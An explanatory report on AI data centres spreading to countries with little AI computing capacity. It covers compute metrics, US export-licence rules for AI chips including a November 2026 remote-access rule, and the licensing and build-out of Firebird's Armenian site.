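# The Spread of AI Data Centres to Smaller Countries: Armenia, Italy and Others

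## What AI computing capacity is and how it is measured

Several countries that had little AI hardware are now installing it. In Armenia, a large data centre opened at Hrazdan in August 2026, built by a private American company around Nvidia chips. Italy is installing a publicly funded supercomputer with more than 8,000 AI chips at Bologna. In this report, "smaller" countries are those with little AI computing capacity, whatever the size of their population or economy. Italy is included because it has very few of the world's AI chips, even though its economy is one of the larger ones.

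AI computing capacity, often called "compute", is the total calculating power of installed AI chips. It is easy to misjudge both how much compute a country has and in what sense the country has it.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. It does many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Most of the chips in the projects described here are Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, which developed from computer-game hardware), mainly the H100, released in 2022, and its successors in the Blackwell family, such as the B200. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI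 hardware, a single chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and the H100 sold for $34,000 at its release.

One chip is far too slow to train a large model, that is, to produce it from data. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives an estimate of 2.1×10^25 operations for training OpenAI's GPT-4. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a single one would need more than 300 years. Ten thousand would need about twelve days at that rate, but in practice they would take several times as long, because some of the work uses slower, more precise arithmetic and chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers train on a cluster, which is a group of many AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one task. Ten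 thousand chips in one hall are therefore much more useful for training than the same number spread across twenty cities.

Inference means running a trained model for its users. Each request uses a few chips for a short time and does not depend on other requests, so an operator can spread the work over many small sites. A data centre far too small to train a leading model could still run one for a country's ministries, hospitals and firms, if someone supplies the model.

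### From the designer to the tenant

Nvidia designs the B200 chip, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), prints it with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part, and TSMC joins the memory and processor into one package. A server maker then mounts the chip in a machine with seven others, or in a rack of 72. An operator installs the machine in a data centre with power, cooling and a network, and either uses it or rents it to a tenant, who may be on another continent.

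So the statement that a country "has" AI chips runs together five questions:

1. Where does the chip stand?
2. Who owns it?
3. Who operates it?
4. Who uses it?
5. Whose permission did it need to get there?

A data centre's owner and its user can be different companies. Epoch AI lists the two in separate columns for the largest sites. Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, is owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic, a competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. This capacity can correctly be counted as SpaceXAI's by owner or as Anthropic's by user.

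Here everyone involved is American and no chip crossed a border after its sale. If the same hall were in another country, the fifth question would matter, because the US Commerce Department might have to grant an export licence before the chips could leave the US, and it could attach conditions.

Each answer also involves a different kind of power. The state where the chip is located can tax the building, regulate it or cut off its electricity. The owner chooses the tenants, subject to any contracts it has signed, and the operator has direct access to the machines. Only the user gets the results. A government that hosts a site but neither owns nor uses it still benefits, but more as it would from hosting a factory than from having its own AI industry.

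### The units in announcements

Companies and governments describe these projects in chips, exaflops, megawatts or money, usually in whichever gives the most impressive number.

Counting chips is simple, but it is among the worst ways to measure computing capacity because chips differ widely in power. In Epoch AI's sales data, an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, has about 0.32 times the computing power of an H100. The H20, a version that Nvidia made for China, has 0.15 times, and AMD's MI300X has 1.3 times. Depending on the model, a thousand AI chips could have the computing power of 150 H100s or of well over 2,000. Growth in chip numbers can also be misleading. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You) reports that shipments of Google's chip rose by about 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power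 doubled.

Computing capacity can also be measured in exaflops per second. A flop is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and an exaflop is a billion billion of them. The rate depends on how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but the calculations faster. As a rough rule, Epoch AI notes, halving the precision doubles the speed. AI models work well with less precise numbers, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

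There is a further doubling to be had on paper. Nvidia's chips contain a shortcut called sparsity: if a developer arranges a model so that two of every four neighbouring values are zero, the hardware skips the zeros and its peak rate doubles. Most models do not have this arrangement, so the ordinary or "dense" rate is usually the honest one. For a machine with 1,000 B200s, Nvidia's specifications give these peaks, in exaflops:

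| Number format | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 | 9 |
| 4-bit | 9 | 18 |

All six figures describe the same machine, and the largest is eight times the smallest. Scientific supercomputers add another complication, because their traditional rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, at which these thousand chips reach about 0.04 exaflops. Readers cannot compare an "18-exaflop" AI machine with a "one-exaflop" scientific machine without knowing the number format behind each figure.

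The H100-equivalent is an attempt to fix this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, takes the peak rate of each chip in dense 8-bit operations, divides it by that of an H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. For the B200, Nvidia gives about 4,500 trillion operations a second against 1,979 trillion for the H100:

4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.3

Eight thousand B200s come to about 18,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing the B200's sparse rate by the H100's dense rate gives a ratio of 4.5, which wrongly doubles the total. American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Chips run faster with shorter number formats, but each number has fewer bits, so the choice of format has little effect on the score. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

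The H100-equivalent is the best common unit available, but it measures theoretical performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large clusters, lists among its limitations that theoretical performance need not match usefulness for large-scale training. For inference the gap is now wide. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew nearly twice as much as its 8-bit capacity over the year to mid-2026. Agents keep a great deal of text in memory, so the speed of memory and of the links between chips matters as much as the speed of arithmetic. By Li's index, according to a Russian-language article on the technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, has eight times the inference capacity of an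 H200, a much larger lead than in 8-bit speed. However, in a check with one actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the calculated throughput. Still, a country with the newest chips probably has more usable inference capacity than its H100-equivalents suggest, and a country with older chips probably has less.

Megawatts measure electricity, and developers like to use them because they often secure the power connection first. Converting megawatts into computing capacity requires a guess about the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a worked example in which each H100 takes 1,500 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and each A100 takes 1,000. At those rates, 100 megawatts could power 67,000 H100s, or 100,000 A100s with the computing capacity of only about 32,000 H100s. A "100-megawatt" site may have 100 megawatts for the computers, 100 for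 the whole building, or a grid connection of that size that the operator hopes to use fully later. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that the chips themselves accounted for only about 11.8 of the 29.6 gigawatts of total AI data centre capacity in late 2025. The rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment.

Money is an even less reliable measure of computing capacity. For chips sold in late 2025, Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.3 times as much computing as a dollar spent on H100s or H200s. A dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times as much, although only Google was buying at that price. Chips are also only part of the total cost. Epoch AI puts Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs. That works out at $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including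 buildings and power, which gives a crude test for other projects. At that rate, a billion dollars should buy roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, and if a government promises far more, the sum may leave out some costs.

### Announced, financed, licensed, delivered, running

A project also changes its meaning as it moves along. The later sections separate five stages.

- **Announced**: a company or government has stated in public that it intends to build.
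- **Financed**: investors, lenders or a treasury have committed the money, as opposed to naming a target.
- **Licensed**: where the chips need an American export licence, the Commerce Department has granted it, for a stated quantity.
- **Delivered**: the chips are in the country.
- **Running**: they have power, cooling and a network, and do work for somebody.

These stages can happen in a different order. A licence can come before the money, and chips can arrive before the electricity does. One site may also be at several stages at once, with one hall running, a second licensed and a third only announced. The opening of a data centre therefore shows that at least part of it is running, but not that everything in the original announcement is.

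Installation, the last step, can take months. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. A newcomer with a new building and an untested grid connection will probably be slower.

### The world's stock

The gap between chips delivered and chips running also affects the world total. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. (Business Today at one point reported this as 17.1 million GPUs, which is a different quantity.) In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running at that date if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million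 if it takes two.

Nobody counts these chips directly, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates their number from other data. For Nvidia and AMD, it splits each company's reported revenue among its products and divides each product's share by an estimated price. The Google estimate is based on the accounts of Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, and the Amazon estimate on the size of known data centres. In most of the resulting ranges, the high figure is about twice the low one. The database covers only the five largest designers, which makes the total too low, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired, which makes it too high. Both effects are probably small.

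The estimates above imply sales of about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. 8-bit capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives roughly 31 million by mid-2026. The growth in new sales gives a similar total. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 25% a quarter. About 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of 2025, so at that rate the first half of 2026 would add some 11 million to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Both calculations use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic.

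The nine-month doubling time applies to the capacity added. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025 and has since grown a little more slowly. Additions are growing much more slowly than in 2023, when Epoch AI estimated that they were increasing about sixfold a year. The United States has received an estimated 72 per cent of total capacity since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A site with 8,000 B200s would hold about 0.06 per cent of the mid-2026 stock, and the industry was selling that much capacity every six or seven hours that summer. To keep the same share for a year, the site's owner would have to expand it to about two and a half times its size.

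## Which countries need an American licence to buy AI chips

A seller needs an export licence from the US Commerce Department to send a server with Nvidia's AI chips to Armenia, but usually not to Italy. This applies even if the server never enters the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and Asian manufacturers build many of the servers, so a server can travel directly from Taiwan to Armenia and still need a licence. The Department has rewritten these rules several times since 2022, most recently in November 2026.

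### Why American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. These regulations apply to goods leaving the United States and to American goods anywhere in the world. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also apply to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or factory equipment. Practically every advanced AI chip meets this test, because its designers use software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, and TSMC's factories use machines from others such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. An AI chip designed in Europe and made by TSMC would probably fall under American law too.

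Most goods under these regulations need no licence. Whether an AI chip needs one depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who is buying it and what the buyer will do with it. BIS can require a licence for an export from the United States, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a "transfer (in-country)", in which the chip stays in one country but gets a new user or a new use. The shipment from Taiwan to Armenia is a reexport. Transfers matter most for the November rule, because BIS uses them to claim authority over chips already running abroad.

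### From China to about forty countries

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. It set limits on a chip's speed and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which were about as fast at AI arithmetic but had slower links. BIS tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 has been enough to bring a chip under the controls, however slow its links. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times that threshold.

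The 2023 rule also covered many more buyers. Until then a trader could import the chips into a third country and resell them to China, or a Chinese company could buy them through a foreign subsidiary. From November 2023 exporters needed a licence to export the chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a legal briefing. They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever it operated.

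The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) picked the 40 countries from a list it already used for other goods. The list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, sorts countries into groups. Group A contains partners, including most of Western Europe in column A:5 and a smaller set of friendly countries in A:6. Group D contains countries of concern, with separate columns for national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). The 2023 rule required a licence for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless it was also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in D:4 but is exempt because it is also in A:6.

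Armenia is in D:1 and not in group A, so its buyers need a licence. Kazakhstan is also in D:1, but it has one mark in group A. An older edition of the list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), places it in column A:4, for members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. Membership does not exempt a country from the licence requirement for AI chips. Italy is in A:5 and not in group D, so a seller can generally ship to an Italian buyer without applying to BIS for a licence.

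These groupings are much older than the AI controls. Eleven of the fifteen former Soviet republics are in group D, all except the three Baltic states and Ukraine. So Armenia probably needs a licence more because of its Soviet past than because of anything it has done with AI chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this list with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to every country, with exceptions that in effect divided countries into three tiers.

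The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. The list in *Part 740*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), includes Italy and nine other EU members. The other 17 members, among them Poland, Greece and Portugal, fell into the middle tier with most of the world, although some of them had needed no licence before. China and the other embargoed countries made up the bottom tier, and BIS would normally refuse them licences.

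Each middle-tier country had a cap of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could raise its country's cap by giving Washington security assurances, and BIS could approve individual data-centre companies for larger amounts. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the cap. Armenia would have been in the middle tier, and a single site there with 6,144 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, would have used 28 per cent of its cap.

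Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade-law briefing *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

### Three changes in 2026 before the November rule

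The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy towards China in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews case by case applications to sell chips to China with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, is below that limit. The B200 is above it.

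The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies to another section of the regulations, and some exporters wondered whether that part had lapsed with the rest of the rule. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, had needed a licence since 17 November 2023 and still did. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to switch off chips they already had.

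In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from group D to group A:5, with special terms for AI chips.

### The rule of November 2026

The May guidance dealt with companies that buy chips, but a Chinese company could also rent them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was a service, not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a company in Beijing that could not import H100s could use thousands of them in a third country without breaking American law.

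BIS set out to end this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed under the number RIN 0694-AK50. It released the text in mid-November and published it on 19 November in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. As an interim final rule it took effect that day, while BIS still accepts public comments. (The text speaks of "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because of a presidential order.)

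Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The licence requirement applies wherever the data centre is, so an Italian operator with Chinese customers can need a licence even though Italy is in A:5.

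**Linked data centres.** BIS counts the combined capacity of sites that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest.

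A chip seller must find out whom the data centre serves and whether companies from restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, most of the law firms read the rule as presuming that the seller knows of a forbidden use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a somewhat milder duty, to resolve a "red flag" before going ahead. The seller must also check the customers' own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule covers a data centre whose tenant is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company.

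An operator that lawfully imports chips to serve local hospitals needs a licence if it later rents half its data hall to a Chinese company, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Sellers must warn their buyers of this (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The licence requirement also applies to data centres that American companies run abroad.

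**The 90-day period.** Data centres that gave restricted companies a "significant" volume of computing before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The law firms point out that BIS defines neither phrase here, though the 12,000,000 TPP limit is the obvious reading of "significant". BIS also does not explain what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

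No licence is needed for **recommender systems** if the restricted company uses the computing only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, and the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. Under this exemption, a Chinese-owned video service can rent chips to choose which clips its users see, but not to generate clips, because BIS excludes any system that produces text, images, audio, video or software.

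BIS will consider licence applications for such data centres case by case, whereas it presumes refusal for most AI chips going to China itself.

### The five added countries

The other main part of the rule requires sellers to get a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Citing a high risk that buyers would divert the chips to China, BIS named these countries individually rather than adding them to group D. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries in the same way.

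A large exception removes the licence requirement if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft, for example, can bring chips into Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. The exception does not extend to group D, which includes Armenia, so an American company building there still needs a licence.

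BIS also formally deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which restored the 2023 list of destinations. By Legal 500's count, about 45 countries now need a licence. The positions of the countries in this report are as follows:

| Destination | Place in the list | Licence for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | A:5 | Not in general |
| Armenia, Kazakhstan | D:1 | Yes; BIS presumes approval |
| United Arab Emirates | A:5 since July 2026 | Usually; BIS presumes approval |
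| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Outside group D, named individually | Yes, unless the recipient is American-owned |
| China | D:5 | Yes; BIS presumes refusal, except for some less powerful chips |

The presumption of approval, described in A&O Shearman's summary, helps Armenia and Kazakhstan considerably. Their projects must still apply for a licence, wait and accept any conditions, but BIS's default is to grant it. The presumption does not help a buyer with a Chinese parent company.

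### How much computing the threshold allows

For the H100, with its TPP of 15,832, the limit works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

More exactly, 757 H100s stay just below the limit and the 758th crosses it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar figure of about 750 from the technology site TechCrunch. For the B200, at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the sum is:

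4,500 × 8 = 36,000

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

A data centre with 6,144 B200s could therefore rent about 5 per cent of its chips to restricted companies without needing a licence. That is 41 of its 768 servers, if each holds the usual eight chips.

This is a small amount of computing. At 1,500 watts for each H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment, 757 of them need a little over one megawatt. Training a model of GPT-4's size on them would take more than five months at their theoretical peak, and probably well over a year in practice. They would be more useful for inference or for training small models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, whose exemption for small orders was more than twice as large.

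The limit is also fixed in TPP, so fewer chips will fit under it with each more powerful generation. It already allows less than half as many B200s as H100s. Most of the operators in the following cases have chips newer than the H100, and even one medium-sized Chinese tenant could take them over the limit.

### The arguments for and against licensing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its case on what a restricted company could do with the chips. Its November rule lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses of advanced models that could threaten American security. If that is a good reason to stop a Chinese company from buying a cluster, it is also a reason to stop it from renting one, because a tenant gets the same results as an owner. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) briefly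 makes this argument for matching the controls on remote access to those on physical shipments.

This is a better argument for controls on users than on countries. BIS justifies the licence requirement for the five added countries by the risk of diversion, meaning that a buyer will pass the chips on to someone who could not have bought them. BIS has few ways to trace a chip once it has left the seller, but a licence requirement lets it examine the buyer beforehand. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of a broader effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies have to develop and run leading models, and so to keep an American lead.

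Some supporters want BIS to go further. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the Republican senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days on whether to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over AI chips.

Nvidia has been the best-known opponent of wide licensing. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out, the company argued that it would weaken American competitiveness and push buyers towards other suppliers. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but Morrison Foerster also mention protests from industry and from American partners and allies before BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025. Under the new administration, BIS then said that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. How far licensing drives buyers away depends on whether Huawei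 or another maker can offer enough good chips, because buyers with no alternative will wait for the licence.

Waiting for a licence hurts the buyer, though, because the world's stock of computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, if a licence takes six months, the chips' share of the world total will be nearly 40 per cent smaller when they arrive than when the buyer applied. Meanwhile, the operator may be paying for an empty building and a power connection.

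Critics also object to how much discretion BIS has. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not published the factors it will weigh in its case-by-case reviews of data centres. BIS can also write to individual companies to tell them that a particular sale needs a licence. The country list gives no firm assurance to a government planning a ten-year AI programme around American chips, because the country's group or the licence rules could change midway. The Emirates moved up in July 2026, and Singapore, which is in A:6, came under a licence requirement four months later.

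WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to regulate the renting of computing capacity at all. BIS supported a bill that would give it this power, the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it once thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS avoids part of the difficulty by treating a change in a chip's use as a transfer of the chip, but a court might not accept this. BIS also now maintains that a licence was already required for chips exported on behalf of a restricted company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's capacity, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about these earlier arrangements open to challenge.

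For the countries in this report, the objections about delay and discretion seem more important than the risk of refusal. Armenia and Kazakhstan have a presumption of approval, and Italy rarely needs a licence. But BIS can attach conditions to each licence, and it has to approve each expansion as well as the first delivery.

### Changes since the rule

On 23 November, after the rule came out, BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its register of companies that need a licence for any item covered by the export regulations. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS will generally refuse these licences. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

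Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, objected that the notice lacked the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. According to Gulf News, BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. The November rule supports BIS because it deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the part that applies the foreign direct product rule to AI chips going to any country.

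BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the list of countries. In late November, members of Congress from both parties were preparing to attach export-control bills to the annual defence legislation.

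## Armenia and Kazakhstan: data centres built by a private American company

Armenia's first large AI data centre stands outside Hrazdan, an industrial town about 45 kilometres from Yerevan. Firebird, a young company with offices in San Francisco and Yerevan, built it in just over six months and opened it on 8 August 2026. Firebird needed an American licence for all of the site's Nvidia chips. It is now preparing a second site in Kazakhstan, where it also needs an American licence.

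### How Armenia got its licences

Armenia's dealings with Nvidia began before Firebird. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan visited the company's Californian office in 2019, according to PAN.am's *Bloomberg* (2026), an Armenian summary of an article by the news agency. In 2024 a state university project wanted to buy 64 H100s. Hakob Arshakyan, a former member of parliament who took part in the talks with the Biden administration, told Bloomberg that the licence took more than six months to negotiate. The project then needed over a year to start the machine, because Armenia had no expertise in building data centres. Arshakyan said it was the largest supercomputer in the region at the time.

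Firebird and its partners applied for a much larger number early in 2025, months before the company presented itself to the public at an Nvidia conference in Paris that June. Armenpress, the state news agency, reported a plan for a $500 million "public-private partnership" with the Armenian government. The project would start in 2026 with thousands of Blackwell chips and have room to grow beyond 100 megawatts. Pashinyan called it Armenia's "Stargate", after OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States, and traced the idea to a 2023 visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (JAMnews' *Armenia aims to become tech hub of South Caucasus*).

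On 8 August 2025 Pashinyan met the presidents of the United States and Azerbaijan in Washington. Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty there, and Armenia and the US signed three memoranda, one of them on AI and semiconductors. The AI memorandum, published in full in Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S*, creates no legal rights or obligations and commits no money. The two governments intend to prevent the diversion of AI resources and to work towards the conditions for raising Armenia's status under American export controls. The memorandum runs for a year and can continue for three more periods. It mentions neither Firebird nor any number of chips. Armenia's export-control status has not risen so far, and the country is still in group D.

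In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American negotiators had made a more valuable promise outside the memorandum, offering to authorise the Firebird chips to bring Armenia to the summit. According to Ostiller's (2026) summary, *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal*, President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff prepared a memo beforehand that included export licences for Firebird. The American ambassador, Kristina Kvien, also asked Commerce Department officials whether they could approve the sale.

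The Journal relied on people involved in the negotiations, but there is also public evidence for the link. Pashinyan said at a press conference in November 2025 that he had personally asked Trump to speed up the approval, and he presented it as part of the peace deal, according to The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project ‘Confidently’ Moving Forward* (2025). So the chips were very probably part of the bargain. That doesn't settle whether Armenia would have come to Washington without them, and Firebird's application was already pending when the talks took place.

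Firebird (2025) announced its American authorisation on 20 November, with Dell as the supplier of the servers. (A Russian summary of the Bloomberg article, ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026), dates a "first batch" to August 2025. This may refer to an earlier permission, since the first large shipment of chips reached Yerevan only in June 2026.)

Vice President JD Vance and Pashinyan presented the second phase at a press briefing during Vance's visit to Yerevan in February 2026. Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* reported that Firebird had obtained a licence for another 41,000 chips, all GB300s, and that the project would grow to $4 billion and about 50,000 chips. In two years Armenia had gone from 64 licensed chips to more than 40,000, although it had stayed in the same group on the American list.

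### What runs and what is planned

Firebird's first building, DC-1, is designed for 6,144 B200 chips and 15 megawatts of power. The chips are equivalent to about 14,000 H100s, or less than 0.05 per cent of the world's stock in mid-2026.

Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, in *Armenia as a Global AI Hub* (2026), gave a speed of 110.6 exaflops. This is the 4-bit rate with sparsity (6,144 × 18,000 trillion operations a second). The dense 8-bit rate is a quarter of that, about 27.6 exaflops. The ministry labelled its figure "FP4 Tensor", which indicates the precision but not the sparsity.

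The ministry also gave the power capacity as 18 megawatts in June, while Firebird's website lists 15. ARKA's *Firebird launches AI factory in Armenia* notes, following the technology site TECHi, that nobody has explained the difference. The smaller figure may cover only the computers, and the larger one the whole building, including cooling. In that case, the ratio of 1.2 between them would be normal.

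The sources conflict more seriously on the number of chips. Լազարյան, in *Հայաստանում բացվել է Firebird-ի Արհեստական բանականության գործարանը*, reported on the opening for Radio Azatutyun, the Armenian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, and wrote of "more than a thousand" GPUs. This number probably comes from the first shipment. On 2 June the high-tech minister, Mkhitar Hayrapetyan, met a plane at Yerevan's airport carrying 1,792 of the 6,144 chips (ARKA's *Armenia receives first NVIDIA Blackwell processors* (2026)). By September Firebird claimed to have deployed all 6,144, according to Telecompaper's *Firebird raises investment estimate for 2nd phase of Armenia AI project*. The two reports are therefore compatible, especially if the remaining chips arrived over the summer. But TECHi found no public figures on how many were in commercial use. There is firm evidence that 1,792 chips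 were delivered in June and that the site was working in August, but the claim that all 6,144 were deployed comes only from the company.

Some of the trade press made a much larger mistake in the other direction. Developing Telecoms' *Firebird launches Nvidia-powered 300MW AI data centre in Armenia* described the site as already having over 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power capacity. Those are Firebird's targets for the end of 2027, and meeting them would require twenty times the present power capacity in about 17 months.

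The targets themselves have moved several times:

| When announced | Size of the whole site | Due |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Thousands of chips, with room for over 100 MW | First chips in 2026 |
| February 2026 | About 50,000 chips | 2026 |
| June 2026 | Over 100,000 chips | End of 2027 |
| August 2026, by Firebird | Over 70,000 chips, 300 MW | End of 2027 |
| September 2026, citing the ministry | Over 100,000 chips, over 400 MW | End of 2027 |

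The June and September figures of 100,000 come from ARKA's *Firebird's AI megaproject enters final stage of phase one construction* (2026) and *WSJ* (2026). The company and the ministry still gave different totals a month after the opening.

Firebird's plans for the second building make the total even harder to determine. Constantin (2026), in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical*, found DC-2 listed at 75,000 VR200 chips, from Nvidia's new Rubin family, and 125 megawatts, with a third building of similar size to follow. DC-2 alone would then exceed the 70,000 chips that Firebird gave as a round figure for the whole site. It would also have under 1,700 watts per chip, compared with about 2,400 at DC-1, although Rubin chips draw more power than B200s. A Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon in one package, and Nvidia has at times counted each piece as a GPU.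 Firebird's list probably does the same, in which case DC-2 would have 37,500 chips in the ordinary sense. Two such buildings and DC-1 would come to about 81,000 chips and 265 megawatts, which is close to the August plan.

The February 2026 licence was for GB300s, which belong to the Blackwell family, so Firebird would presumably need a new or amended licence to fill DC-2 with Rubin chips. The licences it has announced for Armenia cover the first phase and the 41,000 GB300s, or about 47,000 of the 70,000 or more chips.

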